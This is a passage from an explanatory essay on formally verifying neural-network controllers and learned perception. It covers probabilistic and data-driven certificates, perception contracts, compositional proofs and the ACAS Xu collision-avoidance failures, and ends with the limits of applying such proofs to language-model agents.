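Another experiment started from controllers that had received only a fifth of the initial training. When the loop could change only the certificate, it failed on all three tasks. When it could also change the controller, it proved thresholds of 96.7 per cent for the linear system after four rounds and 80.9 per cent for collision avoidance after three, but still failed on the pendulum. The guarantee for the linear system was better than the one obtained after the full initial training. These figures are the highest thresholds that the search proved, and they don't measure how safe the controllers are.

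A proof that permits one failure in ten is of little use for an aircraft. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, explain why higher probabilities are so hard to prove. To prove a probability of p, V has to rise from at most 1 on the initial states to at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe ones, which is a million when p is 99.9999 per cent. In the running example, where the initial and unsafe states are 4 units apart, V would then need a slope of about 250,000 somewhere, and the grid would have to be fine enough to match.

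Badings and colleagues instead train the network on the logarithm of V. The climb is then only from 0 to ln(1,000,000), about 13.8, which requires a slope of about 3.5. The step condition becomes harder for a given network to meet, because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms, but they find that the lower climb matters more in practice. They also compute tighter limits on the steepness of a network and refine the grid only where that could help. With these changes, they report proofs for probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent.

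All of these proofs take the law of motion and the distribution of the disturbance as given. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022), which uses a similar loop to keep a system in a chosen region, lists both among its algorithm's inputs. A small error in the distribution can invalidate a certificate. With V = x⁴/16, if outward pushes have a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.5, the average value of V after one step from x = 4 is 16.1, up from 16. Random motion in continuous time is harder still. According to *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), an earlier method for proving that such systems reach a target safely and stay there had examples with only two state variables and left controller design open.

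### Certificates from recorded runs

Sometimes engineers have only recordings of a system and no equations for it. Suppose they have recorded 1,000 runs from random starting states, and none became unsafe. If the share of all runs that are unsafe were s, the probability of seeing none would be (1 − s)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is below 1 in 100,000 when s exceeds 1.15 per cent. The engineers can therefore claim, with 99.999 per cent confidence, that at most 1.15 per cent of runs are unsafe.

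Statisticians call such a claim probably approximately correct, or PAC. "Probably" refers to the confidence, which allows for an unlucky sample. "Approximately" refers to the share of runs that may still fail. So a confidence of 99.999 per cent doesn't mean that 99.999 per cent of runs are safe.

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, extend this reasoning from runs to certificates. They train a neural network on 1,000 recorded runs of 100 steps until it meets the step condition along all of them. The condition can be mild because each run is finite. The safety certificate may rise at every step, as long as 100 such rises can't take it from its highest value on the initial states to its lowest value on the unsafe states.

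The simple calculation doesn't apply to the trained network, because the runs that would serve as its test were used to train it. Rickard and colleagues therefore look for a compression set, a subset of the runs from which the same training procedure would have produced exactly the same network. If 10 of 1,000 runs are enough, the other 990 act as a test that the network passed without being fitted to them. Their algorithm builds this set during training, adding a run only when reducing the loss on that run would move the weights against the direction that reduces the loss on the runs already in the set. A smaller final set gives a better guarantee, regardless of the number of state variables or weights.

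On a system with two state variables, with 99.999 per cent confidence, they obtained these limits on the share of runs that may fail:

| Property | With a certificate | By testing the runs directly |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 2.6%, after 4.4 hours | 1.1%, after 2.5 seconds |
| Stays safe | 4.4%, after 2.1 hours | 1.1%, after 6 seconds |
| Reaches the goal and stays safe | 3.5%, after 4.1 hours | 1.1%, after 6 seconds |

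An engineer who only wants the percentage should test the runs directly. Rickard and colleagues acknowledge that this is a valid alternative, and justify the certificate as a step towards designing controllers. The time needed to find a certificate depends more on how hard the property is than on the number of variables. For a system with eight variables, whose initial and unsafe states are probably easy to separate, the certificate took 0.28 seconds and gave a limit of 1.9 per cent. The start and separation conditions don't involve the dynamics, so the program checks them at many fixed points instead of along the runs, but doesn't prove them for the states in between.

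The method also works on systems that are sometimes unsafe, for which no ordinary certificate exists. In one test, about 1.3 per cent of runs entered the unsafe region. The certificate took nine hours to compute and gave an upper limit of 38.7 per cent on that rate, while direct testing gave a limit of 3.8 per cent.

### A claim about all runs and a claim about most

Samples can also support a claim about every run, but only with more knowledge of the system and far more data. Rickard and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that samples single steps and uses a limit on how fast the dynamics can change between neighbouring states. For an electric motor with two state variables, the earlier method needed 257,149 samples and about 12 minutes to conclude, with 99 per cent confidence, that the motor is always safe. Rickard and colleagues' method used 1,000 runs and took less than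 a second to conclude, with the same confidence, that at most 1 per cent of runs violate its certificate.

The second claim needs fewer samples because it is weaker. Covering all states requires samples with no large gaps between them, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. On a system with four variables, the earlier method would have had a guaranteed confidence of only 10⁻³⁰ even with 10¹⁹ samples. The method for the weaker claim gave a limit of 2 per cent from 1,000 runs.

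For example, the limited-push machine without disturbances might start anywhere between −5.01 and 5.01, with every position equally likely. The 0.2 per cent of starts beyond 5 in either direction end in the unsafe zone. There is about a 14 per cent chance that 1,000 sampled runs include none of these starts. The engineers would then correctly conclude that at most 1.15 per cent of runs fail. But if an operator always starts the machine at 5.005, every run fails. A verifier with the equations would have rejected any certificate for the full range of starts, however rare the unsafe ones are.

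*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's failure rate as the sum of the probabilities of all inputs on which it fails. These probabilities come from the operational profile, a software engineering term for how often each input occurs in use. The same network can therefore have a different failure rate at every site, and its failure rate can change when the input distribution shifts.

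A PAC limit still holds, in weaker form, after a mild shift in conditions. If no group of runs becomes more than M times as likely as it was during sampling, the limit grows by at most a factor of M. With M = 10, a limit of 1.15 per cent becomes 11.5 per cent, and from M = 87 on it exceeds 100 per cent and gives no information. If the new conditions include starting states that the sampling could never have produced, no such M exists.

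An invariant doesn't depend on how often each starting state occurs, so the proof for |x| ≤ 2 covers all starting states in that range, common or rare. But a heavier load or a weaker motor changes the law of motion, and the invariant then holds only if the change is within its margin. The sampled guarantee is even less reliable after such a change, because the machine may follow runs that never occurred before.

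Some statistical certificates use sampled states instead of sampled runs. According to *Training with Hard Constraints*, these certificates guarantee with high confidence that the conditions hold everywhere except on a small region, whose volume shrinks as the sample grows. However, runs may still visit that region often. Every run of the example machine ends near 0, so a fault in a tiny interval around 0 would affect all of them.

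### Recovering the equations from one run

If the engineers know the general form of the equations, they may need very little data. Let them know that the example machine obeys

next x = a·x + b·clip(x, −1, 1),

but not the numbers a and b. They release it at 2 and record the states 2, 1.4 and 0.68. The two steps give 2a + b = 1.4 and 1.4a + b = 0.68, so a = 1.2 and b = −1. The verifier now has the exact model and can check a candidate for all states.

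Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this idea for neural certificates in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*. They assume a dictionary, a list of functions that contains every term in the true equations and possibly some irrelevant ones. The run must be varied enough to determine all the coefficients. A run of the example machine released at 0.5 would not be varied enough. Its state never goes beyond 1, so clip(x, −1, 1) always equals x, and the record determines only the sum a + b = 0.2.

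They combine the recovered model with a weaker step condition called k-induction. With its original controller, the example machine takes x to −0.4·x above 0 and to 0.5·x below, and it starts between 0 and 1. The set −0.2 ≤ x ≤ 1 isn't an inductive invariant, because 1 leads to −0.4, which is outside the set. But −0.4 leads to −0.2, which is back inside. From any state in the set, the machine is inside again after two steps, and the states in between are safe because they never go below −0.4. The pair (1, −0.4) therefore no longer refutes the candidate.

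A k-inductive certificate is a function B that may rise by up to some ε in a single step but must be no higher after k steps than before. If a run starts with B ≤ 0, B never exceeds (k − 1)·ε during that run, so B must be above that level at every unsafe state. With k = 1, this is an ordinary barrier certificate.

Wooding and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems with two state variables each:

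| System | Dictionary terms | States recorded | k | Neurons in B | Candidate that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 7th |
| Pendulum with a controller | 4 | 5 | 2 | 32 | 8th |
| Exponential and trigonometric terms | 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2nd |

(For the pendulum, a caption in the paper lists one retraining instead of seven.) An SMT solver checked every candidate and returned counterexamples, as in the loops for systems with known dynamics.

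None of the three certificates meets the ordinary condition with k = 1. For the third system, this shows only that this particular B fails the ordinary condition, which does not establish Wooding and colleagues' conclusion that only the k-inductive conditions could give a valid solution. Any system with a k-inductive certificate also has an ordinary invariant, made up of the states with B ≤ 0 and all the states the system passes through in the next k − 1 steps. For the set −0.2 ≤ x ≤ 1, this gives −0.4 ≤ x ≤ 1, the invariant that the ICE loop found for the same machine. The benefit of k-induction is that a simpler function may suffice, and Wooding and colleagues report that it usually took fewer rounds.

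Wooding and colleagues' guarantee covers all states, unlike a PAC guarantee, but it requires noise-free data. If a sensor records 1.37 instead of 1.4 in the example, the equations give a ≈ 1.095 and b ≈ −0.82. In this false model, the machine returns from any distance below 8.6. A verifier would therefore accept |x| ≤ 5.9 as an invariant, although the real machine diverges from any starting point beyond 5. They suggest using existing work on noisy data to extend the method.

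The dictionary is a further assumption, and a short run can't test it everywhere. If the motor overheats and loses strength at distances beyond 4, the record 2, 1.4, 0.68 won't show it, because the run never goes that far. The equations then fit the data perfectly but are wrong beyond 4.

### Checking the model on the machine

A proof about a model can't establish that the machine behaves like the model, that the sensors report the true state, that the engineers thought of every disturbance, or that future operating conditions will resemble today's. Tests can expose errors in a model, but they can't show that it is right in situations nobody tried. Žikelić, Rickard, Wooding and their colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, where the machine and the model agree by construction or differ only in ways the experimenters chose.

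Engineers can, however, check part of the assumption while the machine runs. In the example, a monitor would record each state, compute 1.2·x − clip(x, −1, 1), and compare the result with the next state. As long as the difference stays within 0.3, the proof for |x| ≤ 3.5 applies to the run so far, whether the difference comes from stronger wind, a changed growth factor or anything else.

*ModelPlex* (2014), by Mitsch and Platzer, automatically generates monitors of this kind from a verified model of a hybrid system. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) builds on it and tests the resulting controller and monitors on a commercially available robot. The controllers in that work come from hand-written models and contain no neural network, but a monitor of this kind compares only states, so it would work the same way with a learned controller.

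A monitor raises the alarm only after the model has failed, so the machine needs room to recover. At x = 3.5 the undisturbed next state is 3.2. A single unexpected disturbance of 0.8 takes the machine to 4, outside its proven set, but the controller's limited push can still bring it back if later disturbances stay below 0.2. A single disturbance of 2 takes it to 5.2, and it can't return from there without help. The distance between the invariant and the point of no return therefore determines how large an unexpected disturbance the monitor can catch in time.

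Random disturbances are harder to monitor, because no single push of ±0.7 contradicts a model in which both directions are equally likely. Ten outward pushes in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024 under that model, which is suspicious but not impossible. After those ten pushes, a machine that started at 2 is at 4.6, and three more make it unsafe. A monitor can therefore take almost as long to collect enough evidence against the model as the machine takes to become unsafe.

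Bensalem and colleagues consider verification before deployment insufficient on its own when the environment is open and changing. They call for online monitoring and for statistical estimates from recorded operation, such as the probability that a system will run for the next hour without a failure. Such an estimate needs no equations, but it relies on the next hour being like the recorded hours.

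## Perception, missing specifications and systems made of many parts

The proofs so far assumed that the controller receives the true state or something close to it. In a car that steers by camera, a neural network has to estimate the car's position from an image, so a proof about the whole car depends on how wrong that estimate can be.

### No formula for a pedestrian

A camera with 640 by 480 pixels and 256 levels for each of three colours can produce so many different images that their number has more than two million digits. As noted earlier, no formula picks out the ones that show a pedestrian. The person may be near or far, in a raincoat or a wheelchair, or half hidden behind a van, and each difference changes thousands of pixels. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* that such systems are hard to verify because nobody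 can formally characterise the images that a camera might take of a given scene. Labelled photographs don't cover new images, so if a network reports an empty road for one, the verifier can't tell whether that is a mistake.

Researchers often verify robustness instead, as in the image benchmarks described earlier. This property is a precise formula requiring the network's answer to stay the same if each pixel of one labelled photograph changes by at most a small amount ε. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recounts that the field began with controllers and only later turned to such properties.

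Robustness is a much weaker property than correctness. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. The proof covers only images very close to one photograph, and moving the camera by a few centimetres can change many pixels by far more than ε. The proof also doesn't show how a wrong output would affect the car.

Ladner and colleagues describe one benchmark with more realistic changes to images. It joins a classifier of handwritten digits to a generative network, which turns a short list of numbers into an image. The verifier checks every image that the generator can produce from a small range of those numbers. The changes can look natural, but the proof doesn't cover images that the generator can't produce.

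### How wrong an estimate may be

Nautilus gives the example of a driver whose speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. The driver can still obey the speed limit by keeping the reading 5 miles per hour below it. The driver only needs to know the largest possible error, not how the speedometer works. A perception contract similarly bounds the error in the estimated state, with the bound chosen so that the closed loop stays safe.

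Suppose the machine with the limited push measures its distance from the set point by camera. If the true distance is x and the estimate is y, the next state is 1.2·x − clip(y, −1, 1). The set of distances up to 3.75 remains an invariant if the estimates meet these conditions:

| True distance x | Harmless estimates y |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2.29 | all |
| 3 | −0.15 or more |
| 3.75 | 0.75 or more |

The negative side is symmetric. Near the set point, the camera can fail completely without endangering the machine, because even a full push in the wrong direction keeps it within 3.75. Near the edge, the push must be in the right direction. A simpler contract, that the estimate is never off by more than 3, also keeps the machine safe everywhere in the set, but it rules out many harmless errors.

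In general, a perception contract is a condition on pairs of true and estimated states. If the system is in the invariant and the controller acts on an estimate that the contract permits, the system must stay in the invariant. The contract depends on the plant, the controller and the invariant, so the same network may be good enough for one car but not for another.

### What the contract proves and what images can only test

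Madhusudan, one of the inventors of ICE, is a co-author of the paper by Astorga and colleagues. Their main theorem guarantees that the real system is safe under four conditions, which have very different support:

| Condition | Support |
|---|---|
| The model of the vehicle and its surroundings allows everything that the real ones can do | assumption |
| The invariant holds when the controller receives the true state | proof by existing methods |
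| Every estimate that the contract permits preserves the invariant | proof by a solver, with some exceptions |
| The network obeys the contract in every state the system can reach | tests on images |

The theorem follows by the usual induction. The fourth condition can only be tested, because proving it would require the missing formula for images.

The search for a contract resembles ICE. The learner builds a decision tree over pairs of true and estimated states, and its positive examples are harmless pairs that the network produced on training images. The verifier searches for a pair that the candidate contract permits but that can take the system out of the invariant, and returns it as a negative example. ICE needs implications because whether a state belongs in the invariant can depend on which other states are in it. Here the invariant is fixed in advance, so each pair is harmful or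 harmless regardless of what else the contract permits, and the verifier can label it correctly without using an implication.

The exceptions in the table come from the solver, Gurobi, which approximates trigonometric functions and rounds numbers. It sometimes returns pairs that the candidate already excludes, so Astorga and colleagues recheck its counterexamples with an SMT solver. If none is real, they accept the contract but acknowledge that they haven't strictly proved it.

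They tested the method on simulations of an electric car that follows its lane and a farm robot that drives between rows of corn. In the car, a network called LaneNet estimates the car's distance d from the centre of a 4-metre-wide lane and the angle ψ between the car and the lane. The invariant is based on the Lyapunov function V = √(d² + ψ²).

Requiring that V never increase was too strict because, close to the centre line, a tiny error can put the estimate on the wrong side and make the car steer away from the centre. Likewise, when the example machine is at 0.05 and its estimate is −0.05, it moves to 0.11. Astorga and colleagues therefore also allow V to rise as long as it stays at or below 1. The car starts at most 1.2 metres from the centre and at most 15 degrees off course, so V starts at no more than 1.23. The car's reference point then stays within 1.23 metres of the centre, and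 the lane ends 2 metres from the centre.

The training data came from 24,144 simulated images of three kinds of road, by day and at dawn. The researchers divided the car's positions and headings into 40 regions and looked for a separate contract in each. Under the strict invariant, all the training estimates were harmless in only 22 regions. Under the relaxed one, this rose to 30. A search succeeded if it found a contract that permitted every harmless estimate in its region:

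| System, relaxed invariant | Contract's tests use | Regions with only harmless estimates | Other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 2.8 m/s | errors only | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Car at 2.8 m/s | true and estimated values | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Car at 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | errors only | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Car at 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | true and estimated values | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Farm robot | errors only | 14 of 14 | 4 of 11 |
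| Farm robot | true and estimated values | 14 of 14 | 11 of 11 |

(The paper's text claims 30 of 30 in the second row as well, but two of its tables imply 26.)

One contract applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and pointing back towards it. If the errors in distance and angle add up to less than 0.163, the contract requires only that the angle error in one direction be less than 0.132 radians, about 8 degrees. A separate rule applies to larger errors. Astorga and colleagues doubt that a person could have written such a contract, because people can't predict which errors a trained network will make, or where.

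These contracts identify the regions where the network seems good enough and define precisely what "good enough" means there, but they don't prove that the car is safe. When the car is near the edge of the lane and pointing outwards, LaneNet often fails and the controller drives the car off the road. Some training images from permitted starting states already show this, so the theorem's fourth condition is false for the car as a whole.

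The researchers then recorded 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. Under the relaxed invariant, the contracts classified about 99.9 per cent of the new estimates correctly in the 30 good regions and 80 to 89 per cent in the others. A harmful estimate that the contract rejects counts as a correct classification, so these figures don't measure how often the network obeys its contract. The errors should mostly be false alarms, because a proved contract permits no harmful estimate.

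Engineers can also use a contract to monitor the network. In one image, the car is in the rightmost of three lanes, but LaneNet detects only two lanes. This error is harmless at low speed but not at higher speeds. A monitor that checked only the invariant would miss it on a slow drive, whereas the contract rejects it at any speed. However, the monitor needs the car's true position for comparison, so it works only where other sensors supply it, as on a test track.

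*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, an earlier paper by Hsieh, Li and colleagues, describes the permitted errors with simple shapes such as spheres. On the car, its method took about 5 seconds per region, while the newer method took more than 90 to find its contracts. But in the ten difficult regions, the shapes covered on average only half of the harmless estimates, while the contracts covered all of them.

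Later work uses contracts for other purposes. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, determine the lighting and other conditions under which an aircraft that lands by camera remains stable. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) works in the reverse direction, learning which true states are possible given an estimate so that a controller can allow for all of them. With this method, a quadcopter landed safely despite large perception errors. The learned contract was wrong on fewer than 0.2 per cent of test cases, so the guarantee is statistical at best. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still says that the safety of systems with learned components is hard to analyse because those components lack specifications.

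### Dividing a proof between specialised tools

A perception contract divides one large proof into a claim about the network and a claim about everything else. In 2022, Neider proposed verifying all intelligent systems in a similar way. A standard interface between components would make it possible to split the global specification into a local one for each component, and a specialised tool would then check each one. Neider presented this as a plan for future research and gave no algorithm for finding the local specifications.

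Seshia and colleagues argued in 2017 that engineers should specify the whole system precisely and settle for a "likely" specification of the learned component, inferred from its behaviour. For example, the requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to state without mentioning neural networks. People would write the specification for the whole system, and software would work out those for the components. But Seshia and colleagues also pointed out that systems with learned parts did not yet have a theory of compositional design like the one for digital circuits.

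Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, automate the division for a neural controller and its plant. In the step check, general SMT solvers struggle with the network, and network verifiers struggle with the plant. Zhou and Tripakis therefore insert an intermediate claim, called a bridge, and check two smaller statements:

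- If the state is in the candidate, the state and the network's output satisfy the bridge.
- If the state and the output satisfy the bridge, the next state is in the candidate.

A bridge that mentions only the output may be too weak. For the machine with the limited push, the best such bridge is that the push lies between −1 and 1. The plant's tool would then have to allow a push of +1 at x = 3.75, which leads to 5.5, so the proof fails. The bridge has to specify which pushes occur in which states.

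The algorithm builds such a bridge by splitting the candidate in half wherever the proof fails:

| States | Push | Next state | In the candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.75 to 3.75 | −1 to 1 | −5.5 to 5.5 | not always |
| 0 to 3.75 | −1 to 0 | −1 to 4.5 | not always |
| 0 to 1.875 | −1 to 0 | −1 to 2.25 | yes |
| 1.875 to 3.75 | −1 | 1.25 to 3.5 | yes |

The two mirror-image pieces on the negative side complete the proof. A network verifier computed the second column, and the plant's tool needed only that column to compute the third.

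The algorithm can also refute a candidate. For the candidate from −5.5 to 5.5, repeated splitting produces a piece from about 5.46 to 5.5 in which every state leads to a state beyond 5.5. An ICE learner could use any of these states and its successor as an implication pair.

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on networks that steer an object through a small two-dimensional area. All the networks had two hidden layers, and the candidate invariant was always the same rectangle. In a second series, the object could move anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent of the distance the network chose, and the proof had to cover every possibility. For comparison, they also had the SMT solver Z3 check the whole formula at once, with a one-hour limit.

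| Neurons per layer | Z3 alone | Split proof | Z3 alone, uncertain motion | Split proof, uncertain motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s | 40 s | 0.8 s |
| 48 | 410 s | 0.5 s | 3,002 s | 0.4 s |
| 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s | timeout | 0.5 s |
| 128 | timeout | 2.2 s (refuted) | timeout | 1.4 s |
| 1,024 | timeout | 1.9 s | timeout | 5.2 s |

The largest network needed only 38 splits with exact motion, so network size mattered little. The number of state variables would matter far more, as it does for other methods that split the state space, but the experiments had only two. The plant was also very simple, since the network's output only moved the object by a proportional amount.

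The method lacks a learner. Zhou and Tripakis chose the rectangle by hand and leave the automatic search for candidates to future work. The algorithm may also keep splitting forever, although it always finished in their experiments.

### Correct advice that ends in a near collision

A local specification helps only if it implies something about the whole system. A network verifier could easily prove that the controller with the limited push always pushes towards the set point. But if the machine starts at 5.5, the push is too weak and the machine keeps moving away from the set point.

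The ACAS Xu networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft have the same problem. The system has 45 networks and chooses among them based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. The standard benchmark contains 186 questions about ten properties of the networks alone. One property is that they recommend a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), most verification methods address such questions about a network outside its control loop.

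Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the aircraft can come dangerously close. They made assumptions that favor the system: its sensors are perfect, its own aircraft follows each command immediately, and the other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at constant speed.

Their method rounds the state to a grid before it reaches the networks. The networks then behave like a large table, so the verifier only has to run them, and their size hardly matters. The search starts from the unsafe states, where the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and works backwards one second at a time. For each set of states, it computes exactly which earlier states lead there under each command, then runs the networks to find which of those earlier states receive that command. If the search reaches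 a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, it has found a complete run from a permitted start to a near collision. In ICE terms, this run is a chain of implications that ends in a negative example. If every chain runs out of earlier states before reaching a permitted start, the rounded system is safe.

The search usually found a failure in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such runs without rounding, the original networks failed too. In one run, the system's own aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. Designers usually judge such systems by counting near collisions in simulations with and without the system. Bak and Tran warn that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

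In another run, which lasted 159 seconds, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network receives two very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

A proof covering 3.7 million cases showed that the rounded system is safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. The original system can fail at 964 feet per second.

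Random simulation would have missed most of these failures. In level flight, 1.5 million random encounters produced 17 near collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the same number produced an average of 0.07, so most batches of that size contained none.

The result applies to an early prototype of the networks, not to any system in service. The proof for fast aircraft holds only for the rounded system, so engineers would have to build the rounding into the product to rely on it.

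Unlike a pedestrian detector, these networks have a complete specification. Their designers trained them to imitate a lookup table about 1,000 times as large. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses this table to correct a network's errors. The system checks a small store of table entries for certain inputs before running the network, so the combined system always agrees with the full table. Safety therefore depends on the table, because the combined system will repeat any bad advice in it.

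### A small automaton in place of a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory. Since the sequence can have any length, a verifier can't cover all inputs by splitting one fixed network into cases. One solution is to learn a surrogate, a much simpler model that behaves like the network, and verify that instead.

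The surrogate is usually a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads each item in a sequence. The learner is Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning automata. It queries the network to find out whether particular sequences are accepted, then builds an automaton that fits the answers. The verifier searches for a sequence on which the automaton and the network disagree. In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav searched for such sequences by comparing the automaton with a coarse division of the network's memory into regions. Some of the disagreements exposed mistakes in networks that had classified all their test data correctly.

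Khmelnitsky, Neider and others later added a specification to this loop. For example, a network might read a machine's log of normal readings and warnings, and have to raise an alarm after three warnings in a row. A model checker, a program that explores all behaviours of a finite system, looks for a sequence on which the surrogate breaks this rule. The network then receives any sequence it finds. If the network breaks the rule too, the fault is real. Otherwise, the surrogate was wrong, and the sequence becomes a new example for the learner.

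Implications are unnecessary here as well, because running the network labels every sequence correctly. The difficulty is confirming that a surrogate without faults matches the network. The method compares the network with the specification on random sequences, so any fault it finds is real, but a clean result gives only a statistical guarantee. If the network misses three warnings only when they follow 60 normal readings, random sequences of 20 readings will never reveal the fault.

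### Agents without a state space

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and reads the results before choosing the next one. This is a closed loop, so one might hope to find an invariant for it. According to Seshia and colleagues, any formal verifier needs as input a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove.

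The language model itself has an exact description, since its weights determine the probability of every next word. But its state includes all the text it has processed. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 100,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000, too many for any verifier to check one by one or divide into a manageable number of boxes.

The environment consists of people, websites and other software, and nobody has written down rules for how they respond. Seshia and colleagues already doubted that anyone could list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic. The usual remedy is a model that allows more behaviour than can really occur, but they expected this to produce so many false counterexamples in such a complex setting that verification would become useless. Nobody has defined the unsafe set either, because "serious harm to people" isn't a condition on variables that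 a program can evaluate.

Some verifiers already handle text, but on a much smaller scale. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes classifiers trained on medical queries and on questions about whether a chatbot is human. Another program first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier then checks that small changes of wording don't change the classification. Such a classifier could screen messages before they reach a larger model, but a proof about the classifier doesn't cover what the larger model does with the messages that pass.

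**Guaranteed safe AI.** *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and co-authors including Seshia and Abate, proposes a general approach with three parts: a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. The three parts correspond closely to the verifier's inputs and output in Seshia's earlier paper. The AI system plays the learner's role and doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a wrong proposal fails the check.

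Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proving something about a model does not prove it about the world, and that nobody can model the physical world well enough for the threats that matter most. For example, no accurate model exists of everything a new piece of DNA might do in a human body. One reply is that engineers already use imperfect models safely by adding margins and monitoring whether the assumptions hold. Seshia and colleagues likewise recommend identifying the assumptions about the environment that the proof depends on and checking them continuously during operation. This works for the example machine because its model has one variable and a known limit on the error. The reply is also persuasive for a power grid or a factory, where engineers have measured such limits. But Dickson's objection still holds for an agent that persuades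 people or designs organisms, because nobody has an error limit to put in the proof.

Defining harm is the next difficulty. Designers can avoid a complete definition by confining the agent to actions with simple rules. Suppose an agent can spend money only through a small program that refuses any payment above £100. Engineers can prove that the program enforces this limit, however large the language model is, just as the monitor beside the example machine worked with any controller. But an agent that makes a thousand payments can still spend £100,000, so the program must also track and limit total spending. Like the rule that an aircraft must turn when another is directly ahead, the limit on single payments is true of a component but too weak for the whole system. Payment rules also do not stop the agent from sending someone a harmful message.

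Writing the world model, the specification and the proofs also takes an enormous amount of work, and supporters of the proposal expect AI systems to do much of it. Recent results support that expectation best for proofs. LLM2Cert solved most of the control problems it was tested on, but people had supplied the equations and the unsafe sets, and the systems were small.

Work on writing specifications is at an earlier stage. RC Trust (2026) reports that about thirty researchers, including Neider, met in Japan to discuss using language models in verifying cyber-physical systems. One promising idea was to have the models derive formal specifications from system data and human-written rules. In *NeuroStrata*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) plan to do this for self-driving cars, with a hierarchy of specifications. At the top, for example, pedestrians and vehicles must never overlap in the car's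 description of a scene, and at the bottom, the combined sensors must be accurate to 0.1 metres. So far they have tested only one part of the plan, training a network so that its descriptions of videos agree with a logical formula.

Zheng and colleagues name hallucinated data as a main challenge, and a proof checker does not protect against it. If a language model writes "at most £100 per payment" when its users meant "at most £100 in total", every proof can still be correct, and only a person who reads the specification will notice the mistake.
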